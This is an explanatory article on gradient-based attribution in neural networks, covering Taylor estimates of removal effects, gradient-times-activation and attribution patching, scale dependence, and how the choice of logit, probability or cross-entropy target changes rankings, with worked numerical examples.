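# Gradient-based attribution in neural networks and how the choice of loss changes its results

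## What a gradient attribution is meant to measure

Gradient-based attribution methods rank the inputs or internal parts of a neural network by how much they matter to something the network does. The user picks one number that the network produces, such as the score of a particular answer, and uses calculus to find how strongly that number responds to a small change in each part. The parts with the strongest responses rank highest. The main attraction is efficiency, since a single computation scores every part at once, even in networks with billions of parts.

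People use these rankings in several ways. Someone who wants to know why a classifier took a photograph of a dog for a wolf can score every pixel to see which region the answer depended on. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) mentions debugging and feature selection as uses for such scores. Engineers who want a smaller network can prune it by deleting the lowest-ranked parts. A language model may lose a significant fraction of its attention heads (units that carry information from earlier words to later ones) with no drop in performance, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024). Researchers also use the rankings to find the parts of a language model behind one behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a large-scale comparison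 of such sets of parts, relies on gradient scores because testing each part separately takes too much computation.

### The network and its outputs

A neural network is a long formula made of short ones. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes it as a chain: the input is a list of numbers, the first layer multiplies that list by a table of weights and passes each result through a fixed curve, the next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on to the end. In symbols, each layer computes

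x_next = f(W · x),

where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and f the curve. Training sets the weights. The numbers in the lists, the *activations*, change with every input, and it is mostly these that attribution deals with.

A *component* is any part of the network that receives a score. It can be an input pixel or token (a word or word fragment), a single neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each token position separately), a learned feature, or a connection between two of these. The user chooses how finely to divide the network, from whole layers, which give a few dozen scores, to single neurons, which give an enormous number.

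A classifier or language model's final layer produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer. Logits can be any size and either sign, so the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a language model has to complete "The capital of France is" and has only three possible answers, with logits of 3 for Paris, 1 for Rome and 0 for Madrid. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential and their sum by the same factor.

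Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network was. For classifiers and language models, this is usually the *cross-entropy loss*. When there is one correct answer, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives that answer. Here it is −ln 0.844, or about 0.17. If the correct answer had been Rome, the loss would have been 2.17. The loss is zero only when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 1.

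### The gradient and the backward pass

The *gradient* of a number is the list of its slopes, one for each quantity it depends on. If the slope for some activation is 4, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the number by about 0.04. One could estimate the slopes by nudging each quantity in turn and running the network again, but with n quantities this takes n + 1 runs and gives only approximate slopes. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this with a method that computes the whole gradient exactly, using a fixed multiple of the computation needed for one run, however large n is.

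The alternative rests on the chain rule of school calculus: if z depends on y and y depends on x, the slope of z in x is the slope of z in y times the slope of y in x. Where x reaches z by several routes, the contributions of the routes add up. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the function

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. A forward pass computes and stores the intermediate values: 0.693 for the logarithm, 10 for the product, −0.959 for the sine, and hence 11.652 for y. The *backward pass* then starts at y, whose slope with respect to itself is 1, and moves towards the inputs. The variable x₁ acts through the logarithm, with slope 1/2, and through the product, with slope 5, so its total slope is 5.5. The variable x₂ acts through the product, with slope 2, and through the sine, with slope −cos 5 = −0.284, which makes 1.716. Both slopes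 come out of the same sweep, and with a million inputs it would still take only one.

In the same survey's timing test on a function of 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the function once, while brute-force nudging took almost 29 times as long. The backward method uses more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass.

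Training uses this procedure to find slopes with respect to the weights. To get from one layer to the layer before it, the procedure must also compute slopes with respect to the activations, as Hanada's derivation shows, and attribution uses these slopes. Any software that can train a network can therefore produce a gradient attribution with almost no extra work. The user can take the gradient of any number downstream of the components, and the number they choose is called the *attribution target*.

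### The removal effect

None of this machinery is the point of the exercise. The user wants to know how much a given component matters to a given behaviour, and the most direct way to find out is to take the component away and see what happens. Write F for the attribution target, a for the component's activation on the input in question and a′ for whatever goes in its place. The *removal effect* is

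Δ = F(a′) − F(a),

where every later layer recomputes its values after the swap. If deleting the word "France" from the prompt lowers the probability of Paris from 84% to 20%, the removal effect of that token on that probability is −64 percentage points. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the contribution of a component to a language model's behaviour in nearly these terms, as the size of the average effect, over pairs of prompts, of swapping in the component's value from a second prompt.

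"Taking away" an activation means replacing it with another value, and the definition doesn't say which. Ferrando and colleagues list zero, an average over many inputs, the value from one other input, and a value computed from noisy data. They warn that zeros and noise can push the network into states it never normally enters, so that the damage comes partly from the replacement itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that damage from the replacement dominates the measurements of earlier methods. A removal effect also concerns only one component at a time. If F is the larger of two activations and both equal 1, zeroing either one changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers F from 1 to 0. Still, a removal effect measures what the network does under a stated intervention, and it is the natural thing to check a score that takes less compute against.

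Removing components one at a time is slow because each removal needs its own run of the network. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. At a thousand runs a second, removing them one by one would take about a month, and the results would apply only to that prompt.

### Replacing the runs with a slope

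The gradient gives a way round this. By definition the slope F′(a) is what the ratio (F(a + δ) − F(a)) / δ approaches as the change δ shrinks towards zero. For a small δ the ratio is already close to the slope, and multiplying both by δ gives

F(a + δ) − F(a) ≈ F′(a) · δ.

This is the *first-order Taylor estimate*. It replaces the curve of F with its tangent at a and measures the change along the tangent. For a removal effect, δ = a′ − a, the replacement activation minus the actual one. If a component consists of several numbers, as an attention head does, the estimate is the sum of each slope multiplied by its own change.

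One backward pass supplies the slopes for all components together, so each estimate then costs a multiplication. Kramár and colleagues put the total at two forward passes, one for the original prompt and one for the prompt that supplies the replacements, plus one backward pass. That is the whole economy of the method: three passes where exact removal would need billions. (Scores in common use differ in what they multiply the slope by, if anything, and some of them don't estimate a removal effect at all.)

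Suppose F(a) = 2a + 0.1a², the activation is 1, and removing it means setting it to zero. The true effect of removal is F(0) − F(1) = −2.1. The slope at 1 is 2.2 and the activation changes by −1, so the gradient estimate is −2.2, which is off by about 5%. The error is small because F curves only slightly between 0 and 1.

The S-shaped function F(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns a logit into a probability when there are only two answers. At an activation of 6, F is 0.9975 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025. Multiplying that slope by the change of −6 gives an estimated effect of −0.015. But F(0) is 0.5, so the true effect is −0.4975, more than thirty times as large. The estimate is too small because it uses only the slope at 6, and the curve gets much steeper as the activation falls to zero.

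An error like that can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second component has an activation of 0.5 and feeds an identical curve, and the target is the sum of the two curves. The tangent is accurate for this component, giving an estimate of −0.118 when the true effect is −0.122. The estimates make the second component look eight times as important as the first, but removing the first changes the target four times as much as removing the second.

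Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the error as the true effect minus the estimate and split it into two terms. For a single activation, the leading term is ½F″(a)δ², which is half the curvature of the target times the square of the change. The other term shrinks faster than the leading one as δ gets smaller. In the example with 2a + 0.1a², the leading term is 0.1, which is the entire error. The estimate is therefore accurate when the change is small or the target is nearly linear, but removing a component is often a large change.

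Real networks show both outcomes. An experiment in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank the internal state of one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and compared the fall in the log-probability of the answer with the linear prediction. For the most influential quarter of these states, on eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the median fall was within about 10% of the prediction. However, a median can hide a few large errors, and a few are enough to distort the top of a ranking. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found this pattern in the older model GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

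### A wrong target and a wrong estimate

So far we have assumed that the target F measures the behaviour of interest, but a plausible target can fail to do so. In the example of the three capitals, suppose the behaviour is that the model prefers Paris to its rivals, and the target is the logit of Paris. Component A adds 2 to all three logits and component B adds 1 to the logit of Paris alone, both directly, with no nonlinearity in between. Removing A lowers the logit of Paris by 2 and removing B lowers it by 1, so A ranks first. But only B affects the model's preference for Paris. Removing A leaves all the probabilities unchanged, with Paris at 84.4%, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Removing B cuts the probability of Paris to 66.5%.

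The logit is linear in both components, so the Taylor estimates are exact. A researcher who actually removed each component would get the same −2 and −1, and the same misleading order. The order is misleading because of the choice of target. In the S-curve example, by contrast, the target may have been exactly what the user cared about, but the slope gave a bad estimate of how removal would change it.

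Exact removal corrects a wrong estimate, because it measures the quantity that the slope only approximates, but it does not correct a wrong target, because it measures the effect on whatever number the user has supplied. This limits what one can learn from research on attribution errors. Zhang and Wang, for instance, compare estimates with exact interventions on the same target, so even a perfect match would not show whether the target expressed the behaviour.

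*Explaining by Removing* (2020) presents a framework for methods that actually remove features. It treats how to remove features and which model behaviour to study, such as the probability of the true class or the loss, as separate choices that come before any question of approximation. In work on language models, researchers can choose among many measures of behaviour. Kramár and colleagues mention the next-token loss, the probability of the correct token, and the difference in log-probability between a correct and an incorrect token as common options. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the set of components a search returns often depends on the measure and on the pair of inputs the researcher compares.

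Removing a few of the top-ranked components and measuring how the target changes will often show which fault is present. If the target changes much less or much more than the gradient predicted, the estimate is wrong. If the target changes as predicted but the model still gives the same answers with the same confidence, the researcher has probably differentiated the wrong quantity.

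## Choosing the score: gradient size, gradient times activation, gradient times change

One backward pass gives the gradient of the target with respect to every component, but we still have to choose what to multiply the gradient by. Different choices can rank the same components in opposite orders, even when the target is right and the network is linear.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments. The capital after ten years is

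C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the sums invested. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so anyone with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, and $105,000 of that came from the first. To extend the example, suppose a neighbour put in $99,000 and $5,000 and finished $38,950 ahead. The second investment accounts for all of that lead and a little more. With C as the target F and the neighbour's sums as the replacement values a′, the three calculations are:

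| Score | Formula | Question it answers | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | size of F′(a) | How fast does the target move when the component moves? | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient times activation | F′(a) · a | How much does the component contribute, compared with zero? | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Gradient times change | F′(a) · (a′ − a) | How much would the target change if the component took its value from another case? | −1,050 | 40,000 |

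Because the formula for C is linear, every number in the table is exact, and the scores differ only because they measure different things. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) also separates sensitivities from estimated changes, and argues that researchers should compare methods only within each kind. A regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the problem with comparing across kinds. The plain gradient gave three variables with linear effects a relevance of about 1 whatever their values, so it could not show how much each had contributed to a particular prediction.

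Gradient times activation is gradient times change with a′ set to zero, apart from the sign. Setting a component to zero changes it by −a, so the estimated effect of removing it is −F′(a) · a. The usual score drops the minus sign so that a positive number means the component raises the target. When the target is a loss, a positive score means the component makes the network's answers worse.

### A gate on every unit

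Gradient times activation dates to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for a way to trim small networks by deleting the units that mattered least. They wanted to know how much a network's error E would rise without a given unit. A unit with large outgoing weights may still matter little, because the effects of those weights may cancel, the units they feed may already be saturated, or the unit's own activity may vary so little that a fixed offset could replace it. Measuring the rise in error directly takes a full pass through the training examples for each unit.

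They solved this by imagining a gate α on the unit's output, so that a unit with activation a passes on αa. The unit's relevance is then E with the unit removed (α = 0) minus E with the network unchanged (α = 1). Moving α from 1 to 0 is a change of −1, so the first-order estimate of relevance is −∂E/∂α, evaluated at α = 1.

The chain rule turns this slope into a familiar quantity. Later layers receive only the signal s = αa, so

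∂E/∂α = (∂E/∂s) · (∂s/∂α) = (∂E/∂s) · a.

At α = 1, the signal s equals a, so ∂E/∂α = a · ∂E/∂a, which is gradient times activation. This can be computed without adding the gate to the network. If a unit has an activation of 3 and the slope of the error there is −0.2, its estimated relevance is −(3 × −0.2) = 0.6, meaning that deleting it should raise the error by about 0.6.

Mozer and Smolensky tried the estimate on a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input A always matched the correct output, B and C matched it less reliably, and D was unrelated to it. The network could therefore have solved the task perfectly from A alone. The figures are averages over 100 training runs from different random starting weights:

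| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight into the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, and going by them B would look more than a third as important as A. The relevance estimates pick out A and put the other three near zero, as the true removal effects do. The estimate is far too small, though: actually removing A raised the error by 5.36. (Mozer and Smolensky computed relevance from a different error function than the one they trained on, because the usual one gave poor estimates near the correct output.)

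Trimming required only the ranking of the units by score. The procedure deleted the lowest-ranked unit, retrained the network and scored the remaining units again. On a task with seven input features, of which two were sufficient, it reached a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas random deletion would succeed 9.5% of the time.

The same gate can be applied to a single weight. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) multiplies each weight w by a gate and differentiates the loss L with respect to the gate. The result, written out in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), is w · ∂L/∂w, the weight times its gradient. This standard first-order score for parameters estimates the effect of deleting one connection.

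Lee and colleagues point out that the ordinary gradient measures how the loss responds to adding a small amount to the weight, while the gate's derivative measures how it responds to changing the weight by a small proportion. If w is 2 and the slope is 0.3, adding 0.01 to the weight raises the loss by about 0.003, while shrinking the weight by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.006. Similarly, gradient times activation measures how the loss responds to a small proportional change in the activation.

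### Replacing a component instead of deleting it

Gradient times activation compares an activation with zero, which is often an odd baseline. A head in a language model may have a large output, and therefore a large gradient times activation, on every prompt, even if it does nothing to distinguish one answer from another. Gradient times change avoids this by comparing the head's outputs on two prompts.

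The standard version for language models is *attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes with a pair of sentences. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, copies in one activation from the clean run, and sees how far the target moves back towards the clean answer. Attribution patching estimates the result as

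(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂F/∂a,

with the slope taken on the corrupted run.

The estimate takes the two forward passes and one backward pass already described. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many.

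Any part of an activation that is the same in both runs cancels. If a head has an activation of 10 on both prompts and a gradient of 2, its gradient times activation is 20 but its attribution patching score is zero. That zero is correct when explaining why the model chooses Mary over John, but it would miss a head that makes the model expect a name at all.

Scores also add up within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding scores from different layers makes less sense, because a later head's activation partly results from what earlier heads did, and the sum would count the same influence more than once.

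### Why gradient size depends on the units

Another weakness of gradient size as a measure of importance is that it depends on the scale on which the network stores an activation. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by a positive factor c therefore multiplies its output by c. If we multiply the weights and offset feeding a unit by c, its activation is also multiplied by c. If we then divide its outgoing weights by c, the next layer receives the same signal as before, so the network gives the same output for every input.

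Take two units that feed a target directly. Unit P has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and unit Q has an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 1. Now rescale P with c = 10:

| | Activation | Gradient | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P before | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| P after | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Gradient size puts P first before the rescaling and Q first after it, even though the network behaves the same. Gradient times activation puts P first both times, because the factor of 10 in the activation cancels the factor of one tenth in the gradient. The same is true of gradient times change. If P has an activation of 1 on a second prompt, the score is 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 before and 0.3 × (10 − 20) = −3 after. The factors cancel only if the replacement value rescales too, so it has to be zero or come from the network itself. They do not cancel if the user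 types in a fixed nonzero number.

Weight gradients have the same problem. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in ReLU networks of any depth without normalisation layers, this rescaling doesn't affect the output but changes how fast a unit's incoming weights move relative to its outgoing weights during training. Weight times gradient is unaffected by the rescaling, again because the factors cancel.

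In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) rescaled each of the 256 units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, then compared which half of the units each score kept before and after rescaling. When units were scored by the variance of their activations, the two sets had an overlap of 0.346, where 1 means identical and random choice gave 0.333. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights kept exactly the same units. Asiaee did not test gradients, but by the algebra above, gradient size fails for the same reason. The rescaling was extreme, and units within one layer of an ordinary trained network may well have similar scales. There is less reason to expect this across layers, so ranking units by gradient size across a whole network partly ranks them by the scale of their layer.

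Gradient times activation makes such a ranking possible, but weights in a larger layer can score lower on average just because the layer has more of them. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved a conservation law for weight times gradient. In a ReLU network, the scores of all the weights entering a hidden unit, including its offset, have the same sum as the scores of all the weights leaving it, and both sums equal the unit's own gradient times activation. Every layer of a simple fully connected network without offsets therefore has the same total score. If that total is 6, the average weight scores 0.06 in a layer of 100 weights and 0.0006 in a layer of 10,000.

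Deleting the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network in one step therefore strips the largest layer first. Tanaka and colleagues found that gradient-based pruning of untrained image networks did this, and at high enough compression it emptied the layer and left the network untrainable. The individual scores were reasonable, since one weight among 10,000 usually matters less than one among 100, but they no longer held after thousands of other weights had been removed.

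Some researchers respond by dividing each score by the overall size of its layer's scores, or by taking a fixed number of components from every layer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) includes the second option because a few layers can dominate a joint ranking of all attention heads. Both methods are reasonable for a balanced selection, but the result no longer estimates which removals would change the target most. The top head in an unimportant layer will look as important as the top head in a crucial one.

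### Signs, absolute values and norms

A signed score separates components that push the target up from those that push it down. Taking the absolute value loses this distinction, which is why Ancona and colleagues object to it. When they blanked out pixels with negative scores in an image of a handwritten digit, the target rose, confirming that those pixels had been pushing it down. In Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, all the gradient methods they tested were poor at predicting the sign. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) also reports wrong signs from gradient times activation in a network that judges the sentiment of text. The sign is worth keeping, but in a deep network it should be checked by removing the component before anyone relies on it.

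The choice of score also depends on the purpose of the ranking. Mozer and Smolensky kept the sign, so a unit that seemed to be increasing the error would be removed first. Lee and colleagues took the absolute value because they pruned before training, when the loss is a poor guide to which connections will be useful. They therefore kept any connection with a strong influence on the loss in either direction.

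Taking absolute values also changes what an average score measures. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 0.3 on one sentence and raises it by 0.3 on another. Its average signed score is zero, the same as a head that does nothing, while its average absolute score is 0.3.

Components with many coordinates raise another question of the same kind. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so the gradient at a token is also a list, and the user has to reduce it to one score. Take an embedding of (2, 1) with a gradient of (3, −4):

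- The L1 norm adds the absolute values, giving 7. Multiplied by a small ε, it is the largest first-order change in the target if each coordinate can move by up to ε.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the list, √(9 + 16) = 5. Multiplied by ε, it is the largest first-order change from a nudge of total length ε in any direction.
- The mean is −0.5. It reflects what happens if all the coordinates rise together by the same amount, and there is no reason why a change of word should look like that.
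- Gradient times embedding is 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2, the estimated contribution compared with an embedding of zeros.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested which of these finds the words a classifier relies on. They inserted made-up tokens into real texts and let those tokens decide the correct label, either singly or in pairs. Models trained on these texts got almost every label right when only the inserted tokens could predict it, while models trained without them scored 50%. The researchers therefore knew which tokens ought to top the ranking. They used three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, and measured what share of the shortcut tokens appeared in the one or two top places. They ran the test on BERT, a transformer, and on an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The table gives the range over the nine combinations:

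| Score for each token | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 norm of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

The mean did badly almost everywhere, as expected, since large slopes of opposite sign cancel. It is harder to explain why plain gradient size beat gradient times embedding by a wide margin in BERT, since only gradient times embedding estimates the effect of removing an input.

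This may be partly because an embedding of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, so the effect of moving to it isn't very informative. The rescaling problem also hardly arises here, because all tokens share one embedding table. Multiplying the whole table by c shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because the model has direct connections that bypass its layers. Gradient size can be a good detector of important tokens within one layer of one model. But gradient times embedding usually did better in the LSTM results, so the finding should be tested before it is applied to another model.

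### When sensitivity is the right question

Raw sensitivity is the right score when the change of interest is small. The investor with a spare dollar needs the slopes rather than the contributions. Ancona and colleagues give the example of adversarial perturbations, tiny alterations to an image that make a classifier get it wrong. An attacker, or an engineer defending against one, needs to know which pixels affect the output most per unit of change. A black pixel with a value of zero may be one of them, even though its gradient times activation is zero.

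The first widely known gradient maps for deep image classifiers measured sensitivity in this sense. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman took the gradient of one class's score with respect to every pixel, discarded the sign, and kept the largest value among the three colour channels. They started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows the pixel's importance, and treated a deep network as approximately linear around one image. They interpreted the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most.

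Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on object locations, while they had used only image labels. The maps therefore carried information about location, but this result doesn't show how much each region contributed to the score.

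Raw pixel maps tend to be noisy, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents Grad-CAM as an alternative. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse map of where some visual pattern appears. It averages the class score's gradient over each channel, multiplies the channel's activations by that average, adds up the channels and keeps only the positive values. The result is a smoothed form of gradient times activation that is easier to read than a raw pixel map but has lower resolution and omits negative evidence.

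In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) put Mozer and Smolensky's gate on every attention head of a translation model and of BERT. They scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, taking the absolute value, averaging over examples and then normalising within each layer. They found the absolute value crucial because without it, large positive and negative scores from different examples cancelled out. When they deleted the lowest-scoring heads first, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss of performance.

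They also tried deleting heads in order of the exact effect of removing each one alone. The gradient order did better, even though the gradient can be seen as only an approximation of those effects. The effect of removing one head is a poor guide to what happens when dozens are removed together. Of the 96 heads in one part of the translation model, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and for four of those the translations improved. The experiment therefore supports using the score to guide pruning, but it is much weaker evidence that the score measures what any one head does.

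For explaining a particular behaviour of a language model, attribution patching has largely replaced general importance scores of this kind because it targets a specific difference between two prompts. Nanda recommends using it to narrow the search, then running real activation patching on the top candidates, and Zhang and colleagues give gradient scores the same role in their 2026 survey. General sensitivity scores for heads are still used to reduce the computation networks need. *HeSS* (2026) scores the heads of VGGT, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images, by how sensitive the network's errors are to masking each head's attention. It computes the score separately for two losses, one for camera position and one for scene shape. Many heads affect both, but one head in the thirteenth layer examined matters more for the camera, and another in the nineteenth matters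 mainly for the shape.

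## Choosing what to differentiate: logit, probability, cross-entropy or logit difference

Every score in the previous section needs a target to differentiate. For a network that chooses among answers, the common targets are the answer's logit, its probability, the cross-entropy loss, and the difference between the answer's logit and a rival's. All four depend on the same logits, but they can disagree about which components matter. On a single example, probability and cross-entropy always agree. However, a component can rank first when the target is the logit alone and score exactly zero under the other three.

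### Four gradients from the same slopes

For a component with activation a, let sᵢ be the slope of logit zᵢ with respect to a. Each target is a function of the logits, so by the chain rule its gradient with respect to a is a weighted sum of these slopes, and the targets differ only in the weights.

The gradient of the logit of answer c is s_c, so the slopes of the other logits have zero weight. The gradient of the logit difference between answers c and k is s_c − s_k.

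Probability takes a little more work, and it is easiest to start from its logarithm. Softmax gives p_c = e^(z_c) / S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so

ln p_c = z_c − ln S.

The first term has slope s_c. The slope of ln S is the slope of S divided by S, which is the sum of e^(z_i) · s_i / S over all answers. Since e^(z_i) / S is p_i, this equals p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …, the average of the logit slopes weighted by the probabilities the network currently gives the answers. Writing s̄ for that average,

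slope of ln p_c = s_c − s̄.

If s_c is the slope of answer c's logit with respect to a component, and s̄ is the probability-weighted average of the slopes for all answers, then the slope of ln p_c is s_c − s̄. A component raises the log-probability of an answer if it raises that answer's logit by more than this average. The cross-entropy loss with one correct answer c is −ln p_c, so its slope is −(s_c − s̄). The slope of the probability itself is p_c(s_c − s̄), because a small change in ln p_c is a proportional change in p_c.

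*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same formulas by differentiating softmax directly. It also covers losses whose target probability is spread over several classes. If class i has target probability t_i, the gradient of its logit has weight p_i − t_i in the gradient of the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a network gives three answers logits of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For targets concerning answer 1, the weights are:

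| Target | Weight on s₁ | Weight on s₂ | Weight on s₃ | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 | 0 |
| Log-probability | 0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Logit difference with answer 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference with answer 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Now take four components that feed the logits directly. Each has an activation of 1, so its gradient and its gradient times activation are the same number. Per unit of activation, A changes the three logits by (2, 2, 2), B by (1, −1, 0), C by (0, −3, 0) and D by (0, 0, −4). Multiplying by the weights gives the scores:

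| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Cross-entropy | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.36 |
| Logit difference with answer 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Logit difference with answer 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A has the highest attribution for the logit of answer 1, and C and D have none because neither affects that logit. But C lowers the logit of answer 2 and D lowers the logit of answer 3, so both make answer 1 more likely. For the log-probability of answer 1, C has the highest attribution because it suppresses the more likely of the two alternatives. D affects the logit of answer 3 more than C affects that of answer 2, but answer 3 has a probability of only 9%, so a small fall in its logit adds little to the probability of answer 1. The logit difference between answers 1 and 3 doesn't depend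 on how likely answer 3 is, and D has the highest attribution for it.

Differentiating the probability, log-probability or cross-entropy gives attribution scores with the same ranking by absolute value. The probability scores are 0.665 times the log-probability scores, and the cross-entropy scores are the log-probability scores with the sign reversed.

The agreement holds for one example and one answer. Averaging over examples can make the rankings differ, because the factor p_c varies between examples. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on one example and 10% on another. One component has a log-probability slope of 0.1 on the first example and zero on the second, while another has zero on the first and 0.3 on the second. Their average log-probability slopes are 0.05 and 0.15, but their average probability slopes are 0.045 and 0.015, so the order reverses. The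 results can also differ when the network is wrong, because the loss uses the labelled answer and the user may have differentiated the probability of the predicted one.

These scores are linear estimates, but softmax is nonlinear, so they can differ greatly from the actual effect of a removal. Removing D raises the logit of answer 3 from 0 to 4, which makes answer 3 the most likely and lowers the log-probability of answer 1 by 1.76, almost five times the estimate of 0.36. Removing C lowers it by 1.74, against an estimate of 0.73. D therefore has a slightly larger effect than C, although its estimate was lower. The weight of 0.090 on answer 3 is accurate only while answer 3 remains unlikely. The logit and the logit difference avoid this problem because they leave out softmax, and in this example their estimates are exact. In a deep network, the layers before the logits still add errors.

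### Adding the same amount to every logit

A scores zero on every target except the single logit because of the sums in the weights table. If a component raises all the logits by the same amount u, a target rises by u times the sum of that target's weights, which is 1 for the single logit and 0 for the other targets. As in the example of the three capitals, the shared shift cancels in softmax, even when its size varies with the input.

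Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that logit gradients can be almost anything. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit of a trained classifier changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged for every input. By choosing a suitable g, someone could therefore give the network whatever logit-gradient map they liked without changing any of its predictions.

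Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then drew Grad-CAM maps for a picture containing a soccer ball. In the original network, the map showed where the ball was. In the altered network, the map based on the logit highlighted the top-left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze". The maps based on probability didn't change.

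Further training would not remove the added amount, because it has no effect on the loss and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is therefore zero. Lerma and Lucas infer that a shared term of this kind could arise by accident. Their demonstration uses a few images and a network they altered on purpose, so it does not show how large such terms are in ordinary networks.

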